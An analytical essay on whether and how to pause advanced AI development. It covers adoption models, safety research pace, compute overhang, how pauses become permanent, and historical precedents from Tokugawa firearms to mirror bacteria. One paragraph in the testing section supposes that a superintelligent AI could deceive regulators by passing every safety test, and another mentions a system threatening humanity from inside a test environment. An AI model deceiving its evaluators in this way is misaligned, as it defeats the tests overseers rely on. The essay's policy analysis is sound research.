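The example assumes that people can learn about the danger without using the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a similar assumption in an economic model of how quickly industries should adopt a technology like generative AI. In their model, a disaster may or may not be coming, and if it comes, some industries will be unable to stop using the technology. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will happen, no matter how few industries have adopted it.

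In this model, adoption should start slowly and speed up as confidence grows. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the industries using the technology would then be unable to stop using it, and it would do yearly damage worth one to five times their output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the new technology improves 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, their formula implies that no industry should adopt it for about the first 18 years. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

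If the new technology's advantage is 1.8 points a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Surprisingly, faster progress is a reason to adopt more slowly in the model. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a fast-improving technology would do more harm if it went wrong. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the distant future, where a few years' delay hardly reduces it.

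In the model, private companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that is the same for every industry can slow them down, but it cannot change which industries adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also consider a rule that bars the industries with the greatest potential for harm from using the technology until it has a longer safety record.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. Waiting may be sensible if they can learn in a laboratory, but if harms become visible only when many people use a technology, faster adoption reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 4 in each, and that the later period counts for 90% as much as the earlier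 one. Without learning, AI is worth using only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If one period of use would reveal the harm and people could then stop, it is worth trying if the chance of harm is below about 39%.

Gans finds that when adoption is irreversible, people who would otherwise have adopted AI fully should hold back at first, while those who would have rejected it may want to try a little to see what happens. The idea that irreversibility doesn't always favor waiting is older than the debate about AI. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that the usual advantage of waiting can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, as with the release of genetically modified organisms. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the advantage holds more widely than economists had generally recognized, but it can also fail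 if people are very unwilling to accept less now in exchange for more later.

Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and weaknesses in computer security. Regulators could learn from these harms and respond. But nobody can learn from a technology that kills everyone the first time it fails. Learning by use can therefore reduce an existential risk only if people use weaker versions first and the lessons carry over to stronger ones. Acemoglu and Lensman do not model extinction either. They treat damage as lost output and acknowledge that existential risk may not fit that assumption.

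Gans also points out that regulators need an alternative to switch to. Military priorities shaped the choice of early nuclear reactor designs, and later developers struggled to switch to ones that might have been safer or more efficient. If every AI company builds on the same approach, a pause might reveal a serious flaw when nobody has a substitute. Gans therefore recommends public funding for approaches that the market neglects. In the worked example, such funding would raise the share of fatal cases that people could repair.

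### Learning from the finished system

In Bostrom's 2026 paper, the value of a pause depends heavily on when it happens. Before an advanced AI system exists, safety researchers can study only weaker ones and guess which methods will still work. Once developers have a system that they could deploy, researchers can examine it directly and use it to speed up their own work. Bostrom calls the resulting burst of progress a "safety windfall" and divides the period after that point into four stages:

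- a few weeks or months of very rapid progress
- about a year of fast progress
- several years at roughly the earlier pace, after researchers have solved the easier problems
- an indefinite period of very slow progress

The best pause in this model usually lasts between a few months and a few years. Suppose the risk is 30% when the system first exists, and safety work halves it in the first six months and again over the next year. The risk then falls by 10% of its value each year for five years, and by 2% a year after that.

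| Aim | Best pause | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Longest expected life for people now alive, at Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year | 1.5 years | 7.5% |
| The same, at the actual death rate of about 0.75% a year | 3.6 years | 6.0% |
| Highest chance that humanity survives, at a background hazard of 0.1% a year | 6.5 years | 4.4% |

When safety work lowered a 50% risk by a tenth each year, the best wait ranged from 9 years for people now alive to 38 years for humanity's survival. Here it ranges from 1.5 to 6.5 years, because most of the safety progress comes early. So if Bostrom is right about the windfall, people with very different moral views could agree to pause for at least a year or two, though they would still disagree about when to end the pause.

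The windfall can also be a reason to build the system faster. In the example, 18 months of work on the finished system removes three quarters of the risk, while 18 months of earlier work, at 10% a year, would remove only about 15%. Bostrom finds that it is sometimes best to reach a deployable system sooner and spend some of the time saved studying it. He would keep that pause short if systems close to that level made the world more dangerous, for instance by helping people build biological weapons. Such systems might also lead to new medicines, but he expects clinical trials to delay most of the benefit.

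*Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, describes a similar plan called a "surgical pause", which would start just before anyone builds dangerous AI. It is hard to know when that moment has come. Developers who pause too early use up time and public patience before the most useful research is possible, while those who pause too late already have a dangerous system running. Some participants also worried that a powerful enough system could threaten humanity from inside a closed test environment. In that case, switching it on for study would itself be the dangerous transition, and anything researchers learned would come too late.

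Some historical evidence supports the idea that researchers learn more from real systems. In the same debate, Nora Belrose argued that theoretical work from before modern AI, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, had led researchers into dead ends. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had been right about some things and had even described something like the direction that research later took. Both could be right, but we cannot tell from their exchange whether a finished system would let researchers halve the risk within months. Bostrom assumes rapid early progress but offers no measurements of it.

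### Launching only after passing tests

In the staged model, safety work makes a system less dangerous, but nobody learns more about how dangerous it was to begin with. Bostrom therefore adds tests. The system's initial risk of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, which averages 50%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20% of its value. A system whose current risk is r fails the test with probability r.

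The developers then update their beliefs using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for doing so given new evidence. The average risk falls both because the work makes the system safer and because very dangerous systems rarely pass several tests in a row.

| Tests so far | Average risk from safety work alone | Average risk if the system has passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 40% | 24% |
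| 2 | 32% | 13% |
| 3 | 26% | 8.5% |

A system would pass all three tests about 43% of the time. If it failed the first one, the average risk would be about 64%.

Under the best plan, the launch date therefore depends on test results. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, systems that were not very dangerous initially launch within a year or two. The tests mainly identify terrible systems and are poor at separating moderate risks. A system with a 10% risk has a 90% chance of passing and one with a 20% risk has an 80% chance, so each pass raises the odds that the system is the safer one by only an eighth. Even if the risks stayed fixed, doubling those odds would take about six passes in a row.

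Tests may also fail for a reason that Bostrom's model leaves out. Some participants in the 2023 debate feared that a superintelligent AI might trick regulators into thinking it was safe. Suppose that every system with a starting risk of 50% or more passed every test. After three passes, the average risk would be about 27%, slightly higher than with no tests, because the only systems to fail would be ones with a starting risk below 50%. Someone who trusted the results would believe that the risk was 8.5%.

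Bostrom also stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A company that has promised investors a launch date may learn a great deal from its tests, but it gains no option value if it will launch regardless.

### How much a year of research must achieve

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic, estimates how quickly safety must improve for a delay to be worthwhile. He assumes that a living person has a 0.75% chance of dying each year, and that the existential risk from causes other than AI is 0.1% a year. Another year of waiting is then justified if it lowers the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations receive. Carlsmith thinks researchers could easily achieve this for several years, though perhaps not for decades, because the easiest progress would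 come first.

This is a judgment rather than a measurement, as is the estimate of about one percentage point a year in the 2022 report on AI timelines. Yudkowsky and Soares expect today's researchers to make little useful progress. Researchers can count how often an AI system breaks a rule in a test, but they can't infer from that count how much they have reduced the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If safety work lowered that chance by only 0.05 percentage points a year, a pause to allow more of it would not be justified even by Carlsmith's lower threshold.

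The pace also depends on who does the research. Carlsmith thinks human alignment researchers are so few and so slow that a hard version of the problem would take them a very long time. He would rather have AI systems do most of the work, so a pause must leave them available and give them enough computing power. A halt that banned all work on advanced models would prevent the kind of learning he most wants from a pause. However, the same work could reveal ways to make AI more powerful.

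He expects other uses of the time to take longer. Making people smarter by biological means would probably take more than a decade, since the enhanced researchers would still have to do the safety work afterward. Another option is copying a human brain into a computer in enough detail to reproduce how the person thinks. He cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on this. A much larger effort, especially with help from AI, might speed it up considerably, but a two-year pause would almost certainly end before it succeeded.

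Carlsmith argues that governments and companies should develop the ability to stop before they know whether they will need it, whatever the pace turns out to be. This is another kind of option value. In the worked example, someone who cannot stop gets 0.80, while someone who can gets about 0.90. The ability to stop is worth nothing if the technology is certainly safe, but if there is any doubt, it may still be worth the small effort of developing it. Someone who opposes a pause today could therefore still support preparing for one.

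### Computing power that accumulates during a pause

A pause could also make the eventual transition more dangerous. Chips would keep improving and researchers would find more efficient methods even if nobody trained larger models, so developers could use several years of improvements at once when the pause ended. *Pause For Thought* calls the accumulated hardware a "compute overhang" and explains that gradual progress lets people find and fix problems in relatively simple systems. A sudden jump could skip those systems. Bostrom adds that society would have had less practice living with weaker AI. He warns that, in the extreme case, a pause might last until ordinary consumer computers could run dangerous models, which nobody could then control.

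Progress in methods during a pause could have a large effect. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the eight-month rate, two years of progress in methods would have the same effect as eight times as much computing power, even with no new chips. A developer with a tenth of the computing power used for the best models before the pause could match them after a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so after about four and a half years.

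Methods would probably improve more slowly during a real pause, because researchers test many of their ideas on large models. *Pause For Thought* predicts a very slight slowdown. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if the pause greatly reduces work on AI capabilities and the computing power available for experiments, but does not estimate by how much. Faster chips and better methods could also help safety researchers, much as growing computing power helps the laboratory that delays development in Gan's model.

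The accumulated power is most dangerous if developers release it all at once, and a pause does not have to end that way. Carlsmith argues against assuming a single pause followed by the same race as before. He would let development continue in steps, each requiring evidence that it was safe enough. Developers could then build the intermediate systems that a sudden restart would skip, and researchers could study them. This answers much of the objection if the limits hold after the pause ends. In the worked example, a sudden restart would have to add a risk of about 11% to cancel the benefit of pausing.

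The objection is much stronger against a short pause with no plan for what follows. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute organized an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, for at least six months. *Pause For Thought* reports that most participants in the debate thought the companies would need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway. Such a pause might barely delay those models and would leave no rules in place for the next step.

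Even a gradual restart would need rules that changed over time. If methods kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, the same amount of computing power would be 64 times as effective after four years. A computing limit that kept developers well below the danger level at the start of a pause might then let them exceed that level, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit throughout the pause.

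## How a pause could become permanent

A pause keeps humanity's options open only if somebody can end it. In the example of a technology that is safe with probability 0.8, pausing to look for a fatal flaw is worth about 0.90 of the full future, compared with 0.80 for launching now. Let q be the probability that the pause never ends, and let u be the value of the world without the technology, as a share of the full future. The pause is then worth

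0.99 × [(1 − q) × (0.9 + 0.1u) + q × u]

Here 0.9 is the chance that the technology is safe or that engineers repair it, and 0.1 is the chance that people find a flaw they cannot repair and leave the technology unbuilt. If u is 5%, as before, the pause stops being worthwhile once q exceeds about 11%, and this limit on q rises to about 32% if u is 50%. The limit also depends on how dangerous the technology is today.

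| Chance that the technology is safe today | Highest acceptable q if the unbuilt world is worth 5% | Highest acceptable q if it is worth 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2% | 6% |
| 80% | 11% | 32% |
| 50% | 36% | 99% |

If a technology is probably safe, a pause makes sense only if it is very likely to end. In the bottom right cell, launching now and never building are worth almost the same, so even a pause that nobody expected to end would do little harm.

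In the original example, a pause that collapses before anyone learns anything loses less than one percentage point of the future's value, because people then launch the technology at the original risk. A pause that never ends loses about 75 points, or about 30 if a world without the technology is worth 50% of the future's full value. The figure for the collapsed pause assumes that whoever restarts development is as careful as the people who stopped.

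A pause that lasts too long is much less harmful than one that never ends. If the pause in the example is certain to end, it becomes worse than launching now only after about 123 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year, or about 5,500 years at a hazard of 1 in 45,000 a year. People now alive would lose a great deal from even a few extra decades, but for humanity's survival the main question is whether anything could prolong a pause for centuries.

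### When a moratorium becomes a taboo

Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, gives a 10–50% chance that governments will impose restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. This is not an estimate of q, because such restrictions could eventually end. Barnett does not find a permanent halt particularly plausible.

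He describes three ways a pause could become permanent. Governments could ban advanced AI outright, as many have banned human cloning. They could also extend a pause they meant to be short. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close all its reactors. Or governments could regulate advanced AI so strictly that nobody can build it. New nuclear plants are legal in the United States, but nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements.

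Other moratoriums ended quickly, including the 1974 pause in combining DNA from different organisms and the 2014 pause in research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Barnett's cases are too few to show how often a moratorium becomes permanent. But the nuclear examples show that a pause may not end even when the technology is commercially valuable. They also show that a national taboo may not spread, since other countries kept building reactors.

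The restriction on above-ground nuclear tests began as a moratorium in 1958 and became a treaty in 1963, so such a restriction can last for more than sixty years. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether one could last for centuries. People could also defend a ban for reasons that safety research would never address, such as fear of losing jobs or a simple preference for the status quo, both of which Barnett mentions. Even PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause, accepts in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that AI development as a whole could become taboo or illegal.

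### Leaving the risk to the next generation

A pause could also continue because nobody wants to be the one who ends it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates because the water is cold. An ordinary discount rate could explain that hesitation only if it were about 50% a minute. People who feel this way about a dangerous launch would postpone it on the appointed date, choose a new date, and postpone it again when that date arrived.

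Bostrom adds that a pause could become permanent even if everyone's preferences were consistent over time. The people in charge are seldom very old or very ill, so they might always prefer to wait a few decades. By then, new people with the same preference would have replaced them.

In the simplest version of Bostrom's own model, however, a change of leaders would not cause endless delay, because leaders with the same yearly chance of dying all want to launch at the same level of risk. Suppose that chance is 0.2%, roughly that of a 40-year-old American, and that the transition risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. These leaders would wait about 35 years, until the risk was about 1.2%, and their successors would have no reason to wait longer. But real death rates rise with age. A 40-year-old leader who cares mostly about the next few decades might prefer to put off the launch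 until age 75, and a 40-year-old successor might then do the same.

This kind of postponement has no natural time limit, but the evidence for it is weak. Although individuals often put off unpleasant things, Bostrom offers no example of a government postponing a technology this way for generations.

The computing power that accumulates during a pause could make people more likely to postpone its end. PauseAI quotes an estimate that better hardware alone would make AI systems at least 16 times faster after ten years and 256 times faster after twenty. Barnett points out that people would foresee this jump when the pause ended and might extend the pause to avoid it, which would make the eventual jump larger. PauseAI proposes pausing improvements in hardware and methods too. That would limit the jump, but it would also widen the ban and leave more people with work to resume when it ended.

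### Institutions that depend on the ban

The people who enforce a halt may want it to continue. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) describes legislation proposed in the United States in September 2026 that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. Its officials' jobs and budgets would depend partly on the ban, and they would probably also advise on whether lifting it was safe.

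Few treaties define when their goal has been met. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveys eight arms control and environmental agreements and finds none with criteria for ending the whole agreement. Most of their exit rules cover countries that want to leave before the goal has been met. Finke also warns that some organizations might spend money to keep an AI agreement in force after safe development becomes possible.

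International law can make a pause harder to end. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty with no exit provision generally ends only if every party consents. A single government that benefited from an AI ban could then keep the others bound to it, at least legally. A fundamental change of circumstances can sometimes justify leaving, and Finke thinks the most likely such change would be a country outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking its members.

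Powerful countries have left treaties that no longer suited them. The treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defenses had no end date, but the United States withdrew in 2002, after thirty years. The Washington Naval Treaty ended after Japan gave notice, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals has expired. All three were bargains among a few military rivals, as an AI treaty between the United States and China would be. No country has withdrawn from the biological weapons treaty in more than fifty years, but its tiny staff can hardly be the reason. Self-interested officials therefore seem more likely to prolong a national ban than to hold rival powers to a global one.

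### Fewer researchers, lost skills and collapse

A pause might also last because too few people remained to do the work needed to end it. In many economic models, new ideas depend on the number of people who could have them. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asks what happens in such models when the population shrinks. Women in rich countries already have fewer than two children on average, with rates of 1.4 in Japan and 1.3 in Italy and Spain in the data he uses. In the simplest model, knowledge then levels off at

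A* = A₀ × exp(g / η)

where A₀ is today's stock of knowledge, g is its current growth rate, and η is the yearly rate at which the population shrinks. If both rates are 1%, knowledge and income per person eventually level off at about 2.7 times today's level. If ideas also become harder to find, income ends up only 60–90% higher than today. Progress fades slowly, and in Jones's examples it takes 85 to about 250 years for knowledge to rise halfway to its final level.

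The same reasoning applies to safety research. Suppose research lowers the transition risk at an initial rate k, and this rate shrinks along with the population, which declines at rate η. The risk can then never fall below exp(−k/η) times its starting level. If k is 10% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, this floor is too low to matter. But if k is only 1%, a 10% risk could never fall below about 3.7%, so a pause that could end only when the risk reached 1% would be permanent.

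But safety researchers are a tiny part of the population, so governments could hire more of them for a long time even as the population shrank. Higher birth rates would also help, though Jones finds that reforms to raise them can come too late. In his main example, once yearly productivity growth falls below 0.1%, even a planner who valued people and ideas correctly would let the population decline. If growth starts at 1% and the population shrinks by 0.5% a year, his equations imply that growth would take about 240 years to fall that far. A population trap is a danger for a halt that lasts centuries, and more so if the halt also rules out AI systems that could replace the missing researchers.

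Existing skills might disappear as well. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that Tasmania's small, isolated population lost technology over thousands of years. Kremer thought such losses probably had limited importance for the world as a whole. The advanced chip industry is a closer comparison. If governments shut it down, rebuilding machines like ASML's could take one or two decades, but written records and related industries would make a permanent loss unlikely. In a narrower halt, chips would keep improving for other uses.

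A collapse of civilization could destroy much more. Barnett imagines a stable world regime that maintains a pause for centuries until some shock brings it down. The history of farming gives a loose upper bound of 1 in 4,300 a year on the risk of a permanent collapse. At that rate, the risk would be about 1% over a 50-year pause and 11% over 500 years. But a permanent collapse is itself an existential catastrophe, so it already belongs in the background hazard and should not count again in q. After a temporary collapse, survivors might need a thousand years to rebuild, but the government that enforced the ban would probably be gone.

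### Whether competition would end the pause

Bostrom thinks competition would probably keep a pause from becoming permanent. As long as several companies or countries could build the technology, one of them would eventually decide that the benefits were worth the risk. He worries more about a single dominant developer, or an international body with broad discretion over the timing.

Barnett gives reasons to expect this pressure to grow. A country that broke an AI ban could become enormously rich, and governments have failed to eliminate even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If that continued, and a ban made hardware about ten times more expensive, the cost of training AI would return to its old level in about a decade. Barnett concludes that a pause could last more than a few decades only under something like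 a global police state. One commenter on the essay replied that people and governments would almost certainly abandon the pause before accepting such a state.

National controls have already run into this problem. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* describes how the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026. The company noted that rival systems could already reproduce the vulnerability that had prompted the order. The case illustrates how little suspending one company's models changes when others have similar technology. It is weak evidence of how long a ban on developing new models would last, because the order only halted the use of existing ones.

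Competition is a good reason to doubt that a weakly enforced pause would last forever. It is a much weaker reason when enforcement is strong, because controls that stop rivals from ending the pause too soon would also stop them from ending it later. Anyone who expects near-perfect compliance therefore cannot count on competition to end the pause.

Competition also makes a pause less valuable. Suppose the pause in the original example has a 50% chance of collapsing before anyone learns anything. The highest acceptable q then falls from about 11% to 5%, because the pause is less likely to produce the repairs that would justify the risk of getting stuck.

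### Three forms of pause

Bostrom compares three ways of stopping AI development, which differ greatly in how likely they are to last too long. He gives no lengths or probabilities, so the lengths in the table are rough guesses.

| Form of pause | What would end it | Likely length | Risk of lasting too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading developer spends its lead on safety | A rival catches up | Weeks or months | Very low |
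| One government imposes a moratorium | A change of policy, perhaps under foreign pressure | Years or decades | Higher |
| Governments agree on a global prohibition | A new agreement, or widespread cheating | Decades or more | Highest |

A recent delay at Anthropic resembles the first form. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company postponed its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which he called six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

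A six-week pause has almost no chance of becoming permanent, but it may not achieve much. If safety work lowers the risk by a tenth each year, the pause removes only about 1% of it. If researchers are studying a finished system and halving the risk every six months, the pause removes about 15%. Bostrom suggests that a developer could gain more time by persuading the next competitor to stop too.

A government moratorium can last longer than a pause by one leading developer because domestic rivals cannot end it by catching up. Bostrom thinks its length also depends on the reasons for it. Officials who pause development to solve a particular problem can end the pause by declaring the problem solved, but a political movement that has made superintelligence shameful would find it much harder to do so. Some proposals are for a temporary national pause, though. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace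 the US frontier* recommends temporarily pausing improvements to the most capable models as the first and simplest of four options for the US government.

A global prohibition would stop development everywhere. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require members to prevent work toward superintelligence at home and to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent it in non-member countries. If this worked, it would provide far more time for safety research than a company could, but would also remove the competitors who might otherwise end an outdated ban. Bostrom suggests a smaller agreement, in which the United States and China would suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest AI centers were idle.

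### Expiry dates and conditions for resuming

An expiry date forces the supporters of a ban to win the argument again at each renewal. Suppose a treaty runs for five years at a time and its members have a 90% chance of renewing it at each expiry. It would last about 50 years on average and have a 12% chance of still being in force after a century. If the chance of renewal were 99%, that 12% would rise to 82%. Expiry dates therefore offer little protection when a taboo makes renewal almost certain. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

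Expiry dates can also make the restart more dangerous. Finke notes that developers who expected a ban to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand as soon as it did. He would prefer to raise a limit on training computation in steps, so that the restrictions would not all end at once.

Setting conditions for ending a pause avoids an arbitrary date, but a condition that nobody can meet amounts to a permanent ban. PauseAI wants development to resume when provably safe AI can be built, and would restrict only the largest general models until then. Yet according to Finke, many AI developers treat provable safety as unattainable. A test with a definite result would be easier to pass. Governments could, for example, require a capable system to withstand paid attackers for a fixed time, although passing would show only that those attackers had failed.

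People who wanted to keep the ban could manipulate some of the conditions for lifting it. If development could resume only after a period without serious AI incidents, they could cause an incident. If resuming required a global AI project that included a particular country, that country could keep the ban in place by refusing to join.

Finke's own proposal combines a time limit with conditions. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would work out the conditions for continuing development. The member countries would have to approve those conditions, and if they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also leave on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, for instance if a country outside the agreement was about to catch up. Because the organization would only propose conditions, it could not prolong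 the ban alone.

Gan's safeguard against a permanent pause is a "development deadline", which limits how many months late each milestone in AI capability may arrive, so regulators cannot keep extending a delay. In his scenario the limit is 12 months, roughly the time a rival would need to catch up if the leading country stopped. But regulators can meet both the deadline and his limit on risk only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as he assumes. If it is less productive, they will have to either break the deadline or let development continue at a higher risk than they promised.

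## Whether technologies have been given up before

A halt can go wrong by never ending, but many people doubt that one could last long enough for this to matter. They expect that somebody will eventually build anything that can be built. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, stated this idea more carefully as the "Technological Completion Conjecture". It holds that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology".

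Bostrom's conjecture is about capabilities, so it would still hold if people banned one machine and later gained the same ability from another. It does not imply that people will use every capability they obtain, or that they will obtain it by a particular date. Bostrom accepts that research funding can bring some capabilities forward and leave others until later, but he expects the neglected ones to arrive anyway, either by an indirect route or because general progress eventually makes them achievable with very little effort.

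Bostrom describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might never develop a technology that they could have developed, even though science continued. Successfully giving up an important capability would be an example of the second. So if the conjecture is true, humanity can give up such a capability forever only by accepting stagnation.

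A ban can still delay a technology for a very long time. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that somebody breaks the ban, somebody eventually will, but it has an even chance of lasting about 690 years. The conjecture is therefore a serious problem for relinquishment but not for a pause of a few decades.

People are less likely to miss a capability if many routes lead to it. The economist Matt Clancy gives reasons why people might or might not miss one. The range of possible inventions is very large, people have explored it haphazardly, and an invention that gets an early lead often keeps it. But the useful part of that range may be small, and people could probably discover nature's few universal regularities by many routes.

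### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made Japan the best-known example of a country giving up a weapon. Portuguese travelers brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers for the country's civil wars. From 1607, the new Tokugawa government gathered the gunsmiths in one town, required official permission for every order, and approved fewer and fewer. Perrin thought the samurai welcomed this because a farmer with a gun could kill a trained swordsman. After a rebellion in 1637–38, guns played little part in Japanese warfare for more than two centuries.

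Historians have objected that Japan never gave up the gun. David Howell's *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) shows that peasants kept many guns, mainly to protect their crops from wild animals. Samurai also kept training with firearms. The simplest explanation for the decline in military use is that Japan had almost no wars. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), a survey of technological restraint by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, lists the case as a 250-year ban, but it is better described as strict control of production.

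The policy did Japan little harm while it was at peace and no foreign power threatened it. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japanese firearms were generations out of date, and the country rearmed within a few years. Gunmaking had kept advancing elsewhere, so a halt like this could not have protected humanity from a technology dangerous to everyone.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared, for example, that common gut bacteria might acquire genes from tumor viruses. The request had no legal force, but researchers appear to have followed it.

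The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the experiments could resume with precautions matched to each experiment's estimated danger, such as using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. According to the think tank ORF Middle East, the conference's guidelines influenced the US government's rules for this research and the system of biosafety levels that laboratories now use worldwide.

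The moratorium probably held because few laboratories could do the work, their scientists knew one another, and everyone expected it to end soon. It delayed their work by a few months. A permanent ban would have been much harder to maintain and would have meant giving up much more, since researchers had engineered bacteria to make human insulin by 1978.

Influenza researchers agreed to a similar pause in 2012, after two teams made a bird flu virus that could spread between ferrets. The pause lasted about a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that the US then adopted policies on research with enhanced pathogens. In both cases, scientists stopped briefly and then resumed under closer supervision, as supporters of a pause would hope. Neither case shows that scientists would give up valuable work for good.

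### The biological weapons treaty and the Soviet program

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, a decision that Joy took as his main precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons. Prior (2026) points out in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* that the convention still has no independent body to inspect its 189 member countries.

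The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest biological weapons program in history. The program employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of its work in Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's leaders did not admit the truth until 1992.

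The United States lost little by giving up biological weapons, because its nuclear arsenal was a more reliable deterrent, and germs act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side. The Soviet government also had nuclear weapons but still wanted biological ones, so having a substitute did not guarantee restraint. Biological weapons programs were also easier to hide than nuclear ones, because a vaccine plant can look much like a plant for making biological weapons.

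The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) has probably discouraged many governments from starting weapons programs, but the biology needed to make the weapons has continued to advance. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, warns that the treaty's future depends on whether prevention can keep up with innovation.

### Cloning people and editing their descendants

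When scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, many people expected human clones to follow, but many countries banned reproductive cloning. In 2005, the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. No one has credibly reported the birth of a cloned person in the 29 years since Dolly was announced.

The ban has deprived people of little, because few want a clone and most who want children have other options, such as in vitro fertilization. The procedure would also be dangerous. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, and when Chinese scientists cloned macaques in 2018, dozens of embryos produced two surviving infants. But that experiment brought the ability to clone people closer. Bostrom's conjecture will still be correct if somebody perfects the technique in animals and no one ever uses it on humans.

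The taboo on heritable genome editing, which makes genetic changes that later generations can inherit, was soon broken. In 2015, the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until safety questions had been settled and society broadly agreed. Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

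The affair shows that a taboo is easy to break once the tools are cheap and widespread. But no wave of edited babies followed, so one violation need not end the restraint. Parents can usually avoid passing on a serious genetic disease by testing embryos, which weakens the demand for editing. That demand may grow, however, and in 2025 American start-ups raised money for research on editing embryos. Restoring a taboo after it is broken is enough when each violation harms only a few people, but not when a single violation could kill everyone.

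### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, an international group of scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. According to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), they feared that such bacteria could evade immune defenses and cause disease in people, animals and plants. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, but natural life almost always uses only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Antibodies and many antibiotics might not work against it, and the viruses and microbes that prey on ordinary bacteria might not attack it.

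Scientists stopped working toward mirror life before anyone had created it. Some of the people who warned against it had worked toward it themselves, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, and they believe nobody is pursuing it now. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, also found no known projects, although the European Union, the United States and China had funded some, in some cases as recently as 2019. Experts think the remaining technical problems would take another 10 to 30 years to solve.

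Funders and governments have started to support the halt. ECOticias, an environmental news site, reports that a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium and that two philanthropic organizations have refused to fund attempts to create mirror organisms. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, prohibits federal funding for creating them. Scientists who fail to report prohibited work can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But the policy states that stopping all such research in the country, including privately funded work, would require further legislation. It still allows most purely computational design of new organisms.

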